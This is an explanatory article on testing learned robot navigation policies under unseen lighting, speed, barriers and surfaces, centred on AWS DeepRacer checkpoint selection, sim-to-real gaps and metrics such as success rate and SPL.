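# Testing navigation policies under unseen lighting, speed, barriers and surfaces

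## How a navigation policy is tested under conditions it was not trained on

A navigation policy is a learned function that turns a robot's sensor input, such as camera images, into movement commands. It runs in a loop. The policy computes a command from the latest image, the robot moves a little, and the camera takes another image. *DeepRacer* (Balaji, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes such a policy for a model car that Amazon built for teaching and experiments. The policy takes one small greyscale image as input and outputs one of ten combinations of steering and throttle.

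Engineers usually train a policy in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, and an algorithm makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. The DeepRacer car, for example, earns reward for staying near the centre line. In imitation learning, a person drives the robot, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until its commands resemble the person's. Both methods change the policy's parameters many thousands of times, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Later checkpoints are not always better, because a policy can keep improving in its training setting while getting worse in other settings.

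Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and early attempts end in crashes, so most of it happens in a simulator. Running the resulting policy on a real robot is called sim-to-real transfer. An early success came in 2017, when Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor indoors with a policy that had learned only from synthetic images. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) count this among the founding works of the field. Policies often perform worse after transfer. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) cite drops in performance as high as 24–30% for robot arms that work from camera images.

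Sadeghi and Levine relied on domain randomisation, varying the simulator's appearance or physics during training so that the policy does not come to depend on one setting. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot had to walk through a laboratory while the lighting and camera position varied. It succeeded 41% of the time after training with no randomisation, 48% with the camera randomised, 87% with the lighting randomised and 90% with both. Because the training that produced the 90% result varied the same two things as the test, that result does not show how well the policy handles kinds of variation absent from training.

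### New values and new kinds of change

A held-out condition is a physical setting that the engineers used neither to train the policy nor to choose among its checkpoints. If they test ten checkpoints in bright sunlight and keep the best, bright sunlight is no longer held out, even though they never trained the policy in it.

If a policy gets extra training on the test track, the test no longer measures how it performs in unseen conditions. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, trained small race cars on four tracks, then gave them up to 15 minutes of further training on a fifth, with a new combination of tyre and floor. The results are useful for measuring how fast a policy adapts, but they can't show how it would have driven on the fifth track without the extra training. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018),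 in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, asked researchers to quantify and report any such exposure before the test.

Held-out conditions also differ in how far they lie from training, and a walking robot makes a good example. It followed joystick commands and did not find its own way, but its training ranges are unusually clear. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained one policy on flat simulated ground with a friction coefficient anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0. For that policy:

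- A real floor with a coefficient of 0.8 is a new value within the trained range. Testing there is called interpolation.
- A floor with a coefficient of 0.3 is a value outside the range, and testing there is called extrapolation.
- A slope is a kind of change that training never varied at all.

On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot never fell in ten trials with the policy trained on varied friction, and fell in three of ten with a policy trained at a fixed coefficient of 1.0. If the two policies were equally steady, chance would produce a gap like this about one time in five. The paper gives no friction coefficient for the wet sheet, so it is unclear whether the test was interpolation or extrapolation. The slope is easier to classify because training did not include one. When walking across it, the robot fell in some trials with the varied-friction policy and in nine of ten with a policy trained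 without any randomisation. Varying friction in training seems to have helped a little on the slope.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same distinction on a larger scale, in six simulated control tasks. Each task had a fixed version, a version with parameters drawn from a range, and an extreme version with parameters drawn from outside that range. For a simulated one-legged hopper, friction ranged from 0.5 to 1.1, and the extreme values were 0.2 to 0.5 and 1.1 to 1.4. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, policies succeeded 78% of the time when trained and tested on the fixed version, 71% when trained and tested within the range, and 48% when tested beyond the conditions covered in training. For the hopper alone, the figures were 86%, 40% and 10%. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so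 that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle within the range and fail outside it. The size of such a drop therefore depends partly on the ranges the tester chooses.

Only quantities that can be ordered, such as friction and brightness, have a range, which excludes backgrounds such as an office corridor or a carpeted hall. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ranks interpolation along an ordered quantity as probably the easiest test and a new value of an unordered one as the hardest. New combinations of familiar values fall in between. For example, a slippery floor in dim light is a new combination for a policy trained only on slippery floors in good light and rough floors in dim light.

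A policy may also lack robustness when tested within its training range. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) trained a walking policy in simulation at forward speeds up to 0.5 m/s and ran it on a real robot within the same limits. The policy was less robust there than one from earlier work that had trained at up to 1.5 m/s. Presumably the wider range of speeds had also prepared the earlier policy for differences between simulator and robot that training did not deliberately vary.

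### Light, speed, barriers and surface

**Light** changes the images a policy receives. A dimmer room lowers pixel values, and direct sun adds hard-edged shadows that can resemble a lane marking or an obstacle. However, a camera's automatic settings can offset changes in brightness. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ran four policies on a robot arm at about 520 lux and again at about 45. In the lower light, images from the fixed front camera were only 3% darker and those from the wrist camera 19% darker, most likely because automatic exposure compensated. The arm succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. These results provide almost no evidence of how the policies cope with dark images, because the policies received hardly any. Cowling recommends locking the exposure when testing the policy's own robustness.

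Lighting is also hard to vary on its own. *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025) identifies lighting as the dominant factor in its tests of a four-legged robot at three unfamiliar sites. The robot lined up with the object in 95% of trials outdoors and an average of 91% indoors. But the outdoor site also had a different background and layout, and three sites are too few to separate the effects of these from the effect of lighting.

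**Speed** changes how far the robot travels between decisions. The DeepRacer camera takes 15 images a second, so the car covers about 3 cm between images at 0.5 m/s and about 11 cm at 1.6 m/s. At the higher speed, a steering error can grow over about three times the distance before the policy can correct it.

Speed also uses up grip. To hold a curve of radius *r* at speed *v*, the tyres must supply a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. A flat floor allows at most μ*g*, where μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is 9.81 m/s², so the highest speed at which the car can hold the curve is

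$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

*RoboRacer Arena* (2026) reports a friction coefficient of about 0.83 for a small race car, measured by pulling the car sideways and dividing the force by its weight. At that coefficient, the car can take a bend of half a metre's radius at up to 2.0 m/s, but on a floor with a coefficient of 0.5 the limit is 1.6 m/s. A policy that takes the bend at 1.8 m/s will stay on course on the first floor and slide off on the second, even though it gives the same commands. At 0.5 m/s the bend requires a coefficient of only 0.05, so either floor provides enough grip, and testing a change of floor only at low speed proves little about racing. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) notes that modelling errors too small to matter in urban driving can send a car far off its path near the friction limit. Siegert and colleagues note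 that a car can slide outwards in a corner while still pointing along its intended line, so a safety check based on heading can miss the slide.

**Barriers** has two meanings in this literature. Around the DeepRacer track, barriers are screens that hide the rest of the room. Removing them exposes the camera to furniture, people and windows, which makes the test harder even though the route stays the same. In obstacle courses, barriers stand in the robot's way and change its route, so removing them makes the test easier.

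**Surface** changes alter both friction and appearance. If a car leaves the track where carpet changes to concrete, it may have slipped, or its policy may have misread the new floor colour, and counting failures does not show which happened. Simulated tests vary appearance more often because it is easier to program. Of the 55 simulated environments in the *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation*, 29 vary what the policy observes and 19 vary how the world responds to its actions, but only one varies the response alone. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the motion blur that vibration or wheel slip can cause, but leaves the slip itself to future work.

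### Success rate and SPL

A trial is one run of a policy from a start to success or failure, and the success rate is the share of trials that succeed. The definition of success depends on the test. For a car on a track, it usually means completing a lap without driving off. For a robot sent to a goal, Anderson and colleagues require it to signal that it has finished while within twice its body width of the goal, which is 0.4 m for the simulated robots in their standard tests. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) reports that tests in which a robot follows spoken or written directions typically allow 3 m. Success rates from the two settings are therefore not comparable. With a policy trained on slopes, the robot of Naik and colleagues sometimes stopped halfway across the incline and stood there, which counts as a success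 if the robot only has to avoid falling but as a failure if it has to reach the other side.

Success weighted by path length, or SPL, gives less credit for a success reached by a longer route. The definition that Anderson and colleagues give amounts to averaging a credit *c* over *N* trials:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}, \qquad c = S \times \min\left(1, \frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

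For each trial, *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and *p* is the length of the path the robot took.

Suppose the shortest path is 10 m and a robot makes four trials in normal light. It arrives after 10 m, 12.5 m and 20 m, and fails once. The trials earn SPL credits of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which gives a success rate of 75% and an SPL of 0.575. In dim light it arrives in two of four trials, both times by the shortest path, for a success rate of 50% and an SPL of 0.5. The success rate has fallen by a third but SPL by only about an eighth, so reporting SPL alone would hide most of the drop in success rate.

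SPL has other limitations. It ignores time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that pausing or turning on the spot does not lower the score, and that the shortest path can be slower than a wider, smoother one. SPL also penalises the same detour more on a short route, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns. One wasted metre lowers a trial's score to 0.67 on a 2 m route, but only to 0.95 on a 20 m route. SPL can therefore change simply because added obstacles lengthen the shortest path. On a closed race track, lap time is more informative because the road fixes the route.

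### What a robustness sweep is for

A robustness sweep tests the same policy under a series of changed conditions. People run sweeps for three purposes, and evidence that is good enough for one can be worthless for another.

To report how well a single policy performs, the tester needs conditions like those in which the robot will work, a policy that does not change during testing, and enough trials to estimate each success rate precisely. Robot experiments most often miss the last requirement. Cowling calculates that ten trials per condition would detect a fall in success from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time.

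When comparing policies, fairness matters more than realism. A simulator that is too easy for both policies by about the same amount can still rank them correctly, but any difference in treatment spoils the comparison. Naik and colleagues alternated the trials of their policies because a wet sheet changes as a robot walks over it. The tester must also decide whether to rank policies by their performance in the new condition or by how little performance they lose there. *eNavi* (2026) trained indoor navigation policies by imitation in normal light only, then measured the error of their commands in low light. On the harder routes, the error of the policy with an ordinary colour camera rose from 0.0463 to 0.0514. The error of a policy that also used an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness at each pixel, rose more, from 0.0335 to 0.0467, but was still the lower of the two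 in low light. For a robot that has to work in the dark, the error there matters more than the increase, since a policy that fails in both conditions would show no loss of performance.

Choosing a checkpoint requires a test that is easy enough to repeat for every candidate, which in practice means simulation. Balaji and colleagues ran each DeepRacer checkpoint ten times in the simulator. Simulator scores are useful for this choice if the checkpoints that score well also drive well on the real track, even if the scores differ from real success rates. Only trials on the real track can establish whether they do. The chosen checkpoint's score tends to overestimate its performance, because the best of several noisy scores is usually due partly to luck. This overestimate is called selection bias, and the remedy is to run the chosen checkpoint again, in fresh trials and under conditions that were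 not used to choose it.

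## DeepRacer: choosing a checkpoint by randomised tests in simulation

DeepRacer is a 1/18-scale model car with a matching simulator. Users can race their policies against each other in simulation or run them on the physical car on real tracks. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, provides the software. According to AWS's *Overview* (2026), organisations install the current version in their own cloud accounts.

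Balaji and colleagues choose the checkpoint for the real car by disturbing the simulated car in several ways and seeing which checkpoints still get round the track.

### How training produces checkpoints

According to *Create a model*, a page in AWS's current guide, the car's single camera has a 120-degree lens and produces greyscale images of 160 by 120 pixels. The simulator copies these properties. The policy has no map, and because it works from one still image at a time, it has no direct measure of the car's speed.

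For each image, the policy assigns a probability to each of its ten actions. During training, the program picks actions at random according to these probabilities, which lets the car try alternatives. On the real car, the software always takes the most probable action, as AWS explains in its training guide.

Training takes place in Gazebo, a robot simulator that computes the car's motion and draws what its camera would see. It repeats the same cycle many times:

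1. The simulated car drives a batch of episodes. An episode ends when the car completes the track or leaves it.
2. The program records each image, the action taken and the reward that followed.
3. A learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), uses these records to adjust the policy.
4. The program saves the adjusted policy as a checkpoint.
5. A separate simulation loads the checkpoint and tests it.

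PPO limits how much it changes the policy at once. In its standard form, it adjusts the parameters to increase the average of this quantity over the recorded actions:

$$\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

Here *A* is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual choice in that situation. The ratio *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces *r* with the nearest limit when it falls outside the range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a left turn that worked well had a probability of 10%. Raising the probability to 12% increases the quantity, but raising it further does not, so training on that record stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 12%. Neighbouring checkpoints therefore tend to drive similarly, although many small changes can add up to a very different policy.

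### Why the last checkpoint may not be the best

An early checkpoint usually underfits, meaning its policy has not yet learned to drive the track. It fails in the simulator and will almost certainly fail on the real track. A late checkpoint may overfit. Its policy then depends on details of the simulator, such as the exact shade of the track or response to a steering command, and fails when the real track or car differs slightly.

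An overfitted policy can fail because of many differences between simulation and reality. In an article on the cost of training, AWS lists shadows, wheel friction, worn gears, a weakening battery and smudges on the lens. It recommends stopping when the share of the track that the car completes no longer improves. That is reasonable advice for saving money, but it cannot identify the best checkpoint for the real car. Once the simulated car completes every lap, its completion stays at 100% whether further training makes the policy more robust or more dependent on the simulator.

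The AWS training guide is more cautious, saying that no criterion known in advance identifies the right checkpoint. It suggests taking several candidates, from when the simulated car first completes a loop to when it does so consistently. Someone then has to try them on the real track. Balaji and colleagues wanted to do more of this selection with tests in simulation.

### Naive and robust evaluation

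DeepRacer compares two tests, each of which runs every checkpoint ten times. In naive evaluation, the car always starts from the same place and nothing disturbs its actions. Robust evaluation adds noise to the actions, starts the car from several places and sends it round the track in both directions.

If the car always starts in the same place and the policy always takes its most probable action, the simulator will produce nearly the same lap each time. Ten successes in ten runs then show that the policy can follow one path, but not that it can return to that path after a mistake.

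**Action noise** forces the car off its usual path. If it pushes the car into an awkward position 20 times a lap, a policy that recovers 99% of the time will complete about 82% of its laps (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A policy that recovers 95% of the time will complete only about 36%, though both could score ten out of ten in naive evaluation.

Noise only partly reproduces the faults of a real car. If the simulator draws new noise at every step, errors to the left and right partly cancel, whereas a badly calibrated steering motor pulls the same way every time. Over 20 decisions without correction, random steering errors of a typical size *s* add up to about 4.5*s*, because their sum grows with the square root of the number of decisions. A constant error of the same size adds up to 20*s*. A policy that copes with the noise may therefore still run wide on a car whose wheels point slightly to one side.

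**Starting points** change what the car sees first and how it enters the first bend. Balaji and colleagues had also started training episodes at varied points around the track, so this part of robust evaluation is best understood as a check that the policy has learned the whole track. For the real car, AWS recommends varying the starting position across the lane (left, centre and right), because a policy can be sensitive to it.

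**Reversing direction** changes the balance of left and right turns. On any closed track that does not cross itself, turns in one direction total 360 degrees more than turns in the other. An oval driven anticlockwise has no right-hand bends, so a policy trained only that way may never learn to take one. Reversal also changes the order of the bends and the background behind each.

A single score for both directions can hide a difference between them. If half the runs go each way, a score of five out of ten could come from a policy that completes half its laps in each direction, or from one that always succeeds clockwise and always fails anticlockwise. The second policy is a much better choice for a clockwise race, so testers should score each direction separately.

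### Thirty checkpoints on the real track

To find out whether the simulated tests predicted real driving, Balaji and colleagues trained policies under five regimes and took six checkpoints, numbered between 5 and 30, from each. They ran each of the 30 checkpoints on the real track three times in each direction. The total of 180 real trials is large for an experiment of this kind, but each checkpoint's real success rate is based on six laps, so a single lap changes it by 17 percentage points.

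The real car drove around the track about twice as fast as the simulated one. According to AWS's *Simulated-to-real performance gaps*, the policy makes about ten decisions a second in both the simulator and the car. At twice the speed, the car covers twice the distance between decisions and needs four times the sideways grip in the same bend. The policy cannot compensate, because it cannot tell its speed from a single image. The trials therefore changed the speed as well as the images and the physics, and any of the three could have caused a failed lap. A checkpoint that succeeded had coped with all three together.

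Balaji and colleagues present robust evaluation as a way to identify when to stop training. To be useful for this, its scores must follow real results more closely than naive scores do, at least among the checkpoints someone might plausibly choose. The evidence is a figure plotting simulated and real results, with no correlation coefficient in the text, so readers have to judge the strength of the relationship from the plot.

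They also considered runs of consecutive good checkpoints, which are stronger evidence of a good policy than a single high score. Suppose training saves 30 checkpoints, each of which would complete half its laps on average. The chance that any one of them completes at least eight of ten test laps is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is about 80%. Three such scores in a row would happen by luck less than 0.5% of the time. Because PPO changes the policy gradually, a checkpoint that scores well because its policy is good, rather than by luck, will usually have neighbours that score well too.

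A run of neighbouring checkpoints that all pass does not protect against a weakness they share. If they all rely on the same simulated wall to find a bend, they will pass in the simulator but fail in a room without that wall.

### How far the simulated score can guide the choice

A correlation coefficient would have helped, but only to a limited extent. With six checkpoints in a regime, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That test also assumes the checkpoints are independent, which those from the same training run are not, since each one builds on the last.

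A simulated test can also correlate highly with real performance just by identifying a checkpoint that nobody would have chosen anyway. If checkpoint 5 completed no laps in simulation or on the floor, and the next five all scored ten out of ten in simulation but completed 4, 6, 5, 3 and 6 of their six real laps, the correlation would be 0.86. The test would have identified the checkpoint that could not drive, but it would not have separated the one that completed three real laps from those that completed six.

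Pooling the five regimes would give more data, but only some of the policies had already encountered in training the kind of noise that robust evaluation applies. Training with that noise may well have made them better on the real track too, in which case the regimes with high simulated scores will also have good real results. That would be evidence about how to train, but the question here is which checkpoint to keep from a single training run.

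The correlation across all checkpoints and the correlation within each training regime can have opposite signs. Suppose three checkpoints trained without noise score 2, 3 and 4 out of ten in simulation and complete 2, 1 and 0 real laps, while three trained with noise score 7, 8 and 9 and complete 6, 5 and 4. The correlation is 0.76 across all six but −1 within each regime, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest simulated score in either regime would select the one that completes the fewest real laps. Nothing suggests that the DeepRacer results followed this pattern, but only a comparison within each regime can rule it out.

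The larger limitation of robust evaluation is that it varies the car's actions, starting point and direction, but not the light, the barriers around the track or the surface. A policy that mistakes a patch of sunlight for a lane marking can get a perfect score because the test contains no such patch. Action noise may help a little to prepare for a slippery floor, since both push the car off its path, but it has no similar connection to glare or background furniture. Balaji and colleagues tested some of these changes separately by driving the car under five real-world conditions.

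Extending the simulated test to lighting would be fairly easy, because the training tool documented by the AWS DeepRacer Community can already change the simulator's colours and lighting between episodes. Engineers who also use that setting in training would need to reserve some lighting conditions for the test.

### The "best model" rule in the AWS service

The AWS service also chose a checkpoint for its users, by a simpler rule. According to an undated answer in *deepracer student league what is happening when model training is evaluating*, a thread on Amazon's support forum AWS re:Post, the service saved a checkpoint after each round of training, which was 20 episodes by default with PPO. It then ran the checkpoint for five episodes and recorded the average share of the track completed. The checkpoint with the highest average became the "best model".

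Average completion is more useful than success rate early in training, when no checkpoint finishes a lap. A checkpoint that gets 60% of the way round has learned more than one that gets 10%, but both would have a success rate of zero. Later on, the average can favour the wrong checkpoint. A checkpoint that completes four laps out of five and leaves the track 30% of the way through the other averages 86%. One that leaves the track at 90% every time would be chosen over it, even though it never finishes a lap.

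The starting point also affects how far the car gets. A car whose policy fails at one bend will cover almost the whole track if every episode starts just after that bend, but almost none of it if every episode starts just before. Spreading the starts evenly around the track would bring the average to about 50% wherever the bend is, which is one good reason to vary them even when training included them all.

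Five runs is also a small sample. A policy that completes 70% of its laps on average has a 17% chance of completing all five, and over a long training session several mediocre checkpoints may get a perfect score by chance. Choosing the best of any set of noisy results introduces this selection bias. The current AWS version still defaults to five runs and lets users set any minimum from one upwards. More runs give a more reliable estimate but leave time for fewer rounds of training.

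More runs would not settle what to measure. If several checkpoints complete every lap, average completion cannot separate them, though a harder test such as robust evaluation might. The community's tool can instead keep the checkpoint with the highest reward. Reward can distinguish between two cars that both finish, but only by how well they meet the reward function's criteria. A function that rewards staying close to the centre line will favour the car that does so best in the simulator, but that car may not recover well on a real floor. Speed also matters because the standard measure in DeepRacer evaluation, according to the AWS training guide, is the average time over three consecutive laps, and the checkpoint that finishes most reliably may not be the fastest.

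AWS advises users to check generalisation by evaluating the policy on a track other than the one used in training. This test changes the shape of the road, which robust evaluation does not, but it adds no noise, so a policy could pass either test and fail the other. For someone who will race on a known track, recovering from disturbances is probably more relevant than driving on an unfamiliar track, although failure on every new track would suggest that the policy had memorised the training track.

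HKU SPACE AI Hub's *AWS DeepRacer* (2025) includes a competitor's account of physical racing at AWS's 2024 conference. The competitor recommends training in both directions on a track more complex than the race track, saving several snapshots and testing them on narrow tracks not used in training. The competitor also advises keeping the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions, at 0.5 or above. With natural logarithms, 0.5 is the entropy of a choice among about 1.6 equally likely actions, so a policy below that level has nearly settled on one action for each image. The final stage of training is on the race layout itself, again in both directions. The layout is then no longer held out, but this is sensible for a racer who knows the track in advance. The venue's light and floor remain unknown until the car arrives.

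## DeepRacer on real tracks: changes of speed, light, barriers and surface

Robust evaluation does not cover changes in light, barriers or surface, so Balaji and colleagues tested such changes on real tracks. They trained 17 policies in different ways, chose the checkpoints in simulation, and ran each policy six times under each of five conditions. Each policy therefore has a score out of 30, from 510 trials in total.

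### The five conditions

Two of the conditions are speeds of 0.5 m/s and 1 m/s. An operator sets the real car's throttle by hand, so the same policy can drive the same track at either speed.

In the **sunlight** condition, the sun casts bright patches and shadows on the track. In the **no barriers** condition, the testers remove the screens around the track, so the room that was hidden behind the screens appears in the upper part of the image.

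The **tape track**, a course marked out with tape, differed from the usual track in its width, floor, surrounding clutter, lighting and car speed. A failure there cannot be attributed to any one of these five differences. Testing them one at a time would have taken five more conditions, or another 510 trials for the 17 policies. The tape track is more useful as a test of how policies might perform at a new venue, where everything changes at once.

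### What the policies scored

These are some of the totals:

| Policy | Completed trials out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, trained on Track B | 12 | 40% |
| Trained on Track D | 13 (printed total) | 43% |
| Trained at 0.33 m/s | 4 | 13% |
| Trained at 2.33 m/s | 24 | 80% |
| Colour augmentation | 26 | 87% |
| Best combination of methods | 27 | 90% |

Tracks B and D are simulated training tracks. The five results in the Track D row seem to add up to 14, but the printed total is 13. The difference is too small to matter here, because the policy performs about as well as the default one with either total.

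Colour augmentation randomly changes the colours of the training images. Because the policy sees only shades of grey, it effectively practises with lighter and darker versions of the track, the lines and the surroundings. Colour augmentation alone more than doubled the default score. The best combination completed only one more trial, which is too small a difference to rank the two.

The totals also show the fewest trials a policy can have completed in its worst condition. Completing every trial in four conditions gives 24, so a policy with 27 must have completed at least three of six trials in every condition, and one with 26 at least two. The policy with 24 could have failed every trial in one condition, and the default policy could have failed every trial in three. For someone who plans to race indoors on a track with barriers, the results for those conditions are more useful than the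 total.

Balaji and colleagues also recommend a lower entropy bonus, which is a training reward for keeping entropy high. Their table has no row for it, so the 510 trials do not directly support this advice. *DeepRacer on Physical Track* (Koparan and Javadi, 2024) provides some support, citing work by Revell, Welch and Hereford (2022) in which lower entropy, a simple reward and a small set of actions gave the best real-world driving.

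### How speed changes the task

Between one image and the next, the car travels a distance *d* equal to its speed *v* divided by the number of images per second, *f*:

$$d = \frac{v}{f}$$

At 15 images a second, the car travels 3.3 cm between images at 0.5 m/s, 6.7 cm at 1 m/s and 10.7 cm at 1.6 m/s. Balaji and colleagues report laps of about 11 seconds at 1.6 m/s. The policy receives about 165 images over such a lap, compared with about 530 at 0.5 m/s.

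These distances depend on the software. *DeepRacer: How to master physical racing?* (2024), an article by a competitor on AWS's community site, gives 30 images a second for the real car and 15 for the simulator. At 1.6 m/s, the real car covers 5.3 cm between images at 30 images a second, but it would cover 16 cm between decisions at the ten decisions a second that AWS describes.

The delay between taking an image and turning the wheels also causes a steering error that grows with speed. Suppose the delay is 0.2 seconds, and the car drives straight on for that long after reaching a bend of radius *r*. If it travels a distance *x* in that time, it ends up about *x*²/(2*r*) outside its intended line. For a bend with a radius of 1 m, the error is 0.5 cm at 0.5 m/s, 2 cm at 1 m/s and 5 cm at 1.6 m/s. Doubling the speed quadruples the error. A policy can avoid this error by starting to turn early,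 but only if it learned to do so in training.

Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024), in *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance*, tested this on 1:10 scale cars. They trained steering policies by imitation at about 0.7 m/s or 1.1 m/s, then counted collisions with the walls over ten laps at each speed:

| Policy | Collisions at low speed | Collisions at high speed |
|---|---|---|
| One image, trained slow | 0 | 10 |
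| One image, trained fast | 16 | 2 |
| Three images, trained slow | 0 | 20 |
| Three images, trained fast | 19 | 8 |

Policies trained at low speed turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall. Policies trained at high speed turned too early at low speed and hit the inside wall, even though slow driving looks easier. Three consecutive images contain information about speed, but this did not help policies trained at only one speed. At a new speed, the images differ from one another by more or less than they did in training, so they were unfamiliar to the policies.

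In a second experiment, Tampuu and colleagues added delays to a car driving at about 2 m/s. The ordinary policy could still drive at its training speed with a computing delay of 49 milliseconds, but not with 74. The car travels about 10 cm during the shorter delay and 15 cm during the longer one. Policies trained to predict the driver's command 50 milliseconds after each image, instead of at the same moment, could handle the 74-millisecond delay. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) reports a simpler solution. The researchers reduced their car's top speed from 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s because network delays were holding up the steering.

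The DeepRacer policy trained at 0.33 m/s completed only 4 of 30 trials when driving faster, which fits the pattern that Tampuu and colleagues found. The policy trained at 2.33 m/s does not fit that pattern, since it completed 24 of 30 trials at speeds well below its training speed.

The training method may explain part of this. Tampuu and colleagues removed collisions from their training data, so their policies saw few examples of recovery, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning at high speed makes many mistakes and can learn to correct them. The simulator may also contribute, because some versions of the DeepRacer simulator pause the simulation while the policy computes its next command, according to the competitor's article. A policy trained with little delay has less need to learn to turn early, even at high speed, so it is less likely to turn too early when the car slows down.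 Nobody seems to have tested either explanation on the DeepRacer car.

### Commanded speed and actual speed

A test labelled "1 m/s" is accurate only if the tester keeps the car at that speed. Tampuu and colleagues found that the speed produced by a fixed throttle changed as the battery drained and the motors warmed up, so they kept raising the throttle to hold lap times steady. A tester who doesn't do this could run one policy on a fresh battery and the next on a weak one, and mistake the effect of speed for a difference between the policies.

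When the policy has some control over its speed, the gap can be much larger. *RoboRacer Arena* compared two policies on a real 1:10 scale car that senses the track with lidar, a laser rangefinder. Both policies trained at a nominal 1.5 m/s, one in an older, flat simulator called F1TENTH Gym and the other in a new three-dimensional one. On the real car, the first policy completed its run at 1.5 m/s but crashed after nine, eight and three laps at commanded speeds of 3, 4 and 5 m/s, respectively. The second completed ten laps at each of 4, 5 and 6 m/s without crashing.

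The second policy looks far more robust to speed, but it also slowed down more for corners. It averaged 1.55 m/s in corners, compared with 2.21 m/s for the first policy, which therefore needed about twice as much grip in the same bend. The first policy also set the faster best lap, 11.32 seconds against 12.16. Slowing down for corners is sensible for a racing policy to learn, so the result still counts in the second policy's favour, but it doesn't show that the policy could take corners at four times its training speed. There were also only nine runs.

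Holding the speed constant gives a cleaner test. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) tested a scaled car, trained only in simulation, at constant speeds of 1, 3 and 5 m/s. The test used a 90-degree corner, which the training track lacked, so either the unfamiliar corner or the speed could cause a failure. Comparing the three speeds helps to separate these causes because the corner stays the same.

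### Why simulated progress can rank policies wrongly

Balaji and colleagues report each policy's progress in simulation as the average share of the track it covered. The policy trained at 0.33 m/s scored 100% but completed only 4 real trials, while the one trained at 2.33 m/s scored 57.9% and completed 24. Choosing between them by simulated progress would have meant picking the policy that completed fewer real trials.

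The two scores come from tests of very different difficulty. Each policy drives at its training speed in the simulator, but the operator sets the speed on the real track. The grip a car needs in a bend grows with the square of its speed, so the fast policy needed about 50 times as much grip as the slow one in the same simulated bend (2.33² ÷ 0.33² ≈ 50). At 1 m/s on the real track, the slow policy needs about nine times as much grip as it did in training, and the fast policy needs less than a fifth as much.

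A score of 100% at 0.33 m/s is therefore weak evidence that a policy can drive well at 1 m/s. To make the simulated scores comparable, testers could override each policy's speed with the one planned for the real car. If that isn't possible, they should compare only policies trained at the same speed.

Matching the speed may not be enough. Koparan and Javadi trained 12 DeepRacer policies that all drove at 1.4 m/s in simulation, then ran them all at the same throttle setting on the real track. They counted how often each policy left the track in three simulated laps and eight real ones, putting the car back each time.

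Three policies tied for the best result in simulation, leaving the track once each. On the real track, they left it 24, 44 and 53 times. The best policy on the real track left it 17 times there and four times in simulation, which put it in the lower half of the simulation ranking. Across all 12 policies, the simulated and real counts were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

One training setting shows the mismatch especially clearly. The batch size is the number of recorded driving steps that the learning algorithm uses for each small adjustment of the policy. Koparan and Javadi tried three sizes, with four policies for each:

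| Batch size | Times off track in 12 simulated laps | Times off track in 32 real laps |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 21 | 147 |
| 128 | 16 | 119 |
| 512 | 6 | 180 |

The largest batch size performed best in simulation and worst on the real track, possibly because larger batches fitted the policy more closely to the simulator, though the experiment did not test this. The simulated test was also weak because it used only three undisturbed laps, and one more excursion could have changed several places in the ranking. A test with more laps and some action noise might have predicted the real results better.

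The ranking on the real track was not completely stable either. Koparan and Javadi reran their three best policies from two other starting points. The policy with the fewest excursions from the first two points (17 and 19) had 20 from the third, where another policy had 13.

The same study also tested barriers in the sense of objects placed on the track. In simulation, two policies using stereo cameras and lidar each drove three laps past two objects and together hit an object once in 12 passes. On the real track, Koparan and Javadi started the car a short distance before each object, and it hit the object in 16 of 20 attempts. Poor driving may have caused some of these collisions, since a policy with the same sensors and no objects to avoid left the real track 19 times in three laps, compared with twice in three simulated laps.

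Simulation did get the order right in Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*. They wanted to stop the car from steering jerkily, so they penalised a policy in training for giving very different commands for similar images. A refined version relaxed the penalty when the car was slow or earning little reward, which let it react more sharply in bends. The success rates were:

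| Policy | In simulation (100 runs) | On the real track (15 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 59% | 47% |
| Smoothing | 87% | 60% |
| Smoothing, refined version | 95% | 73% |

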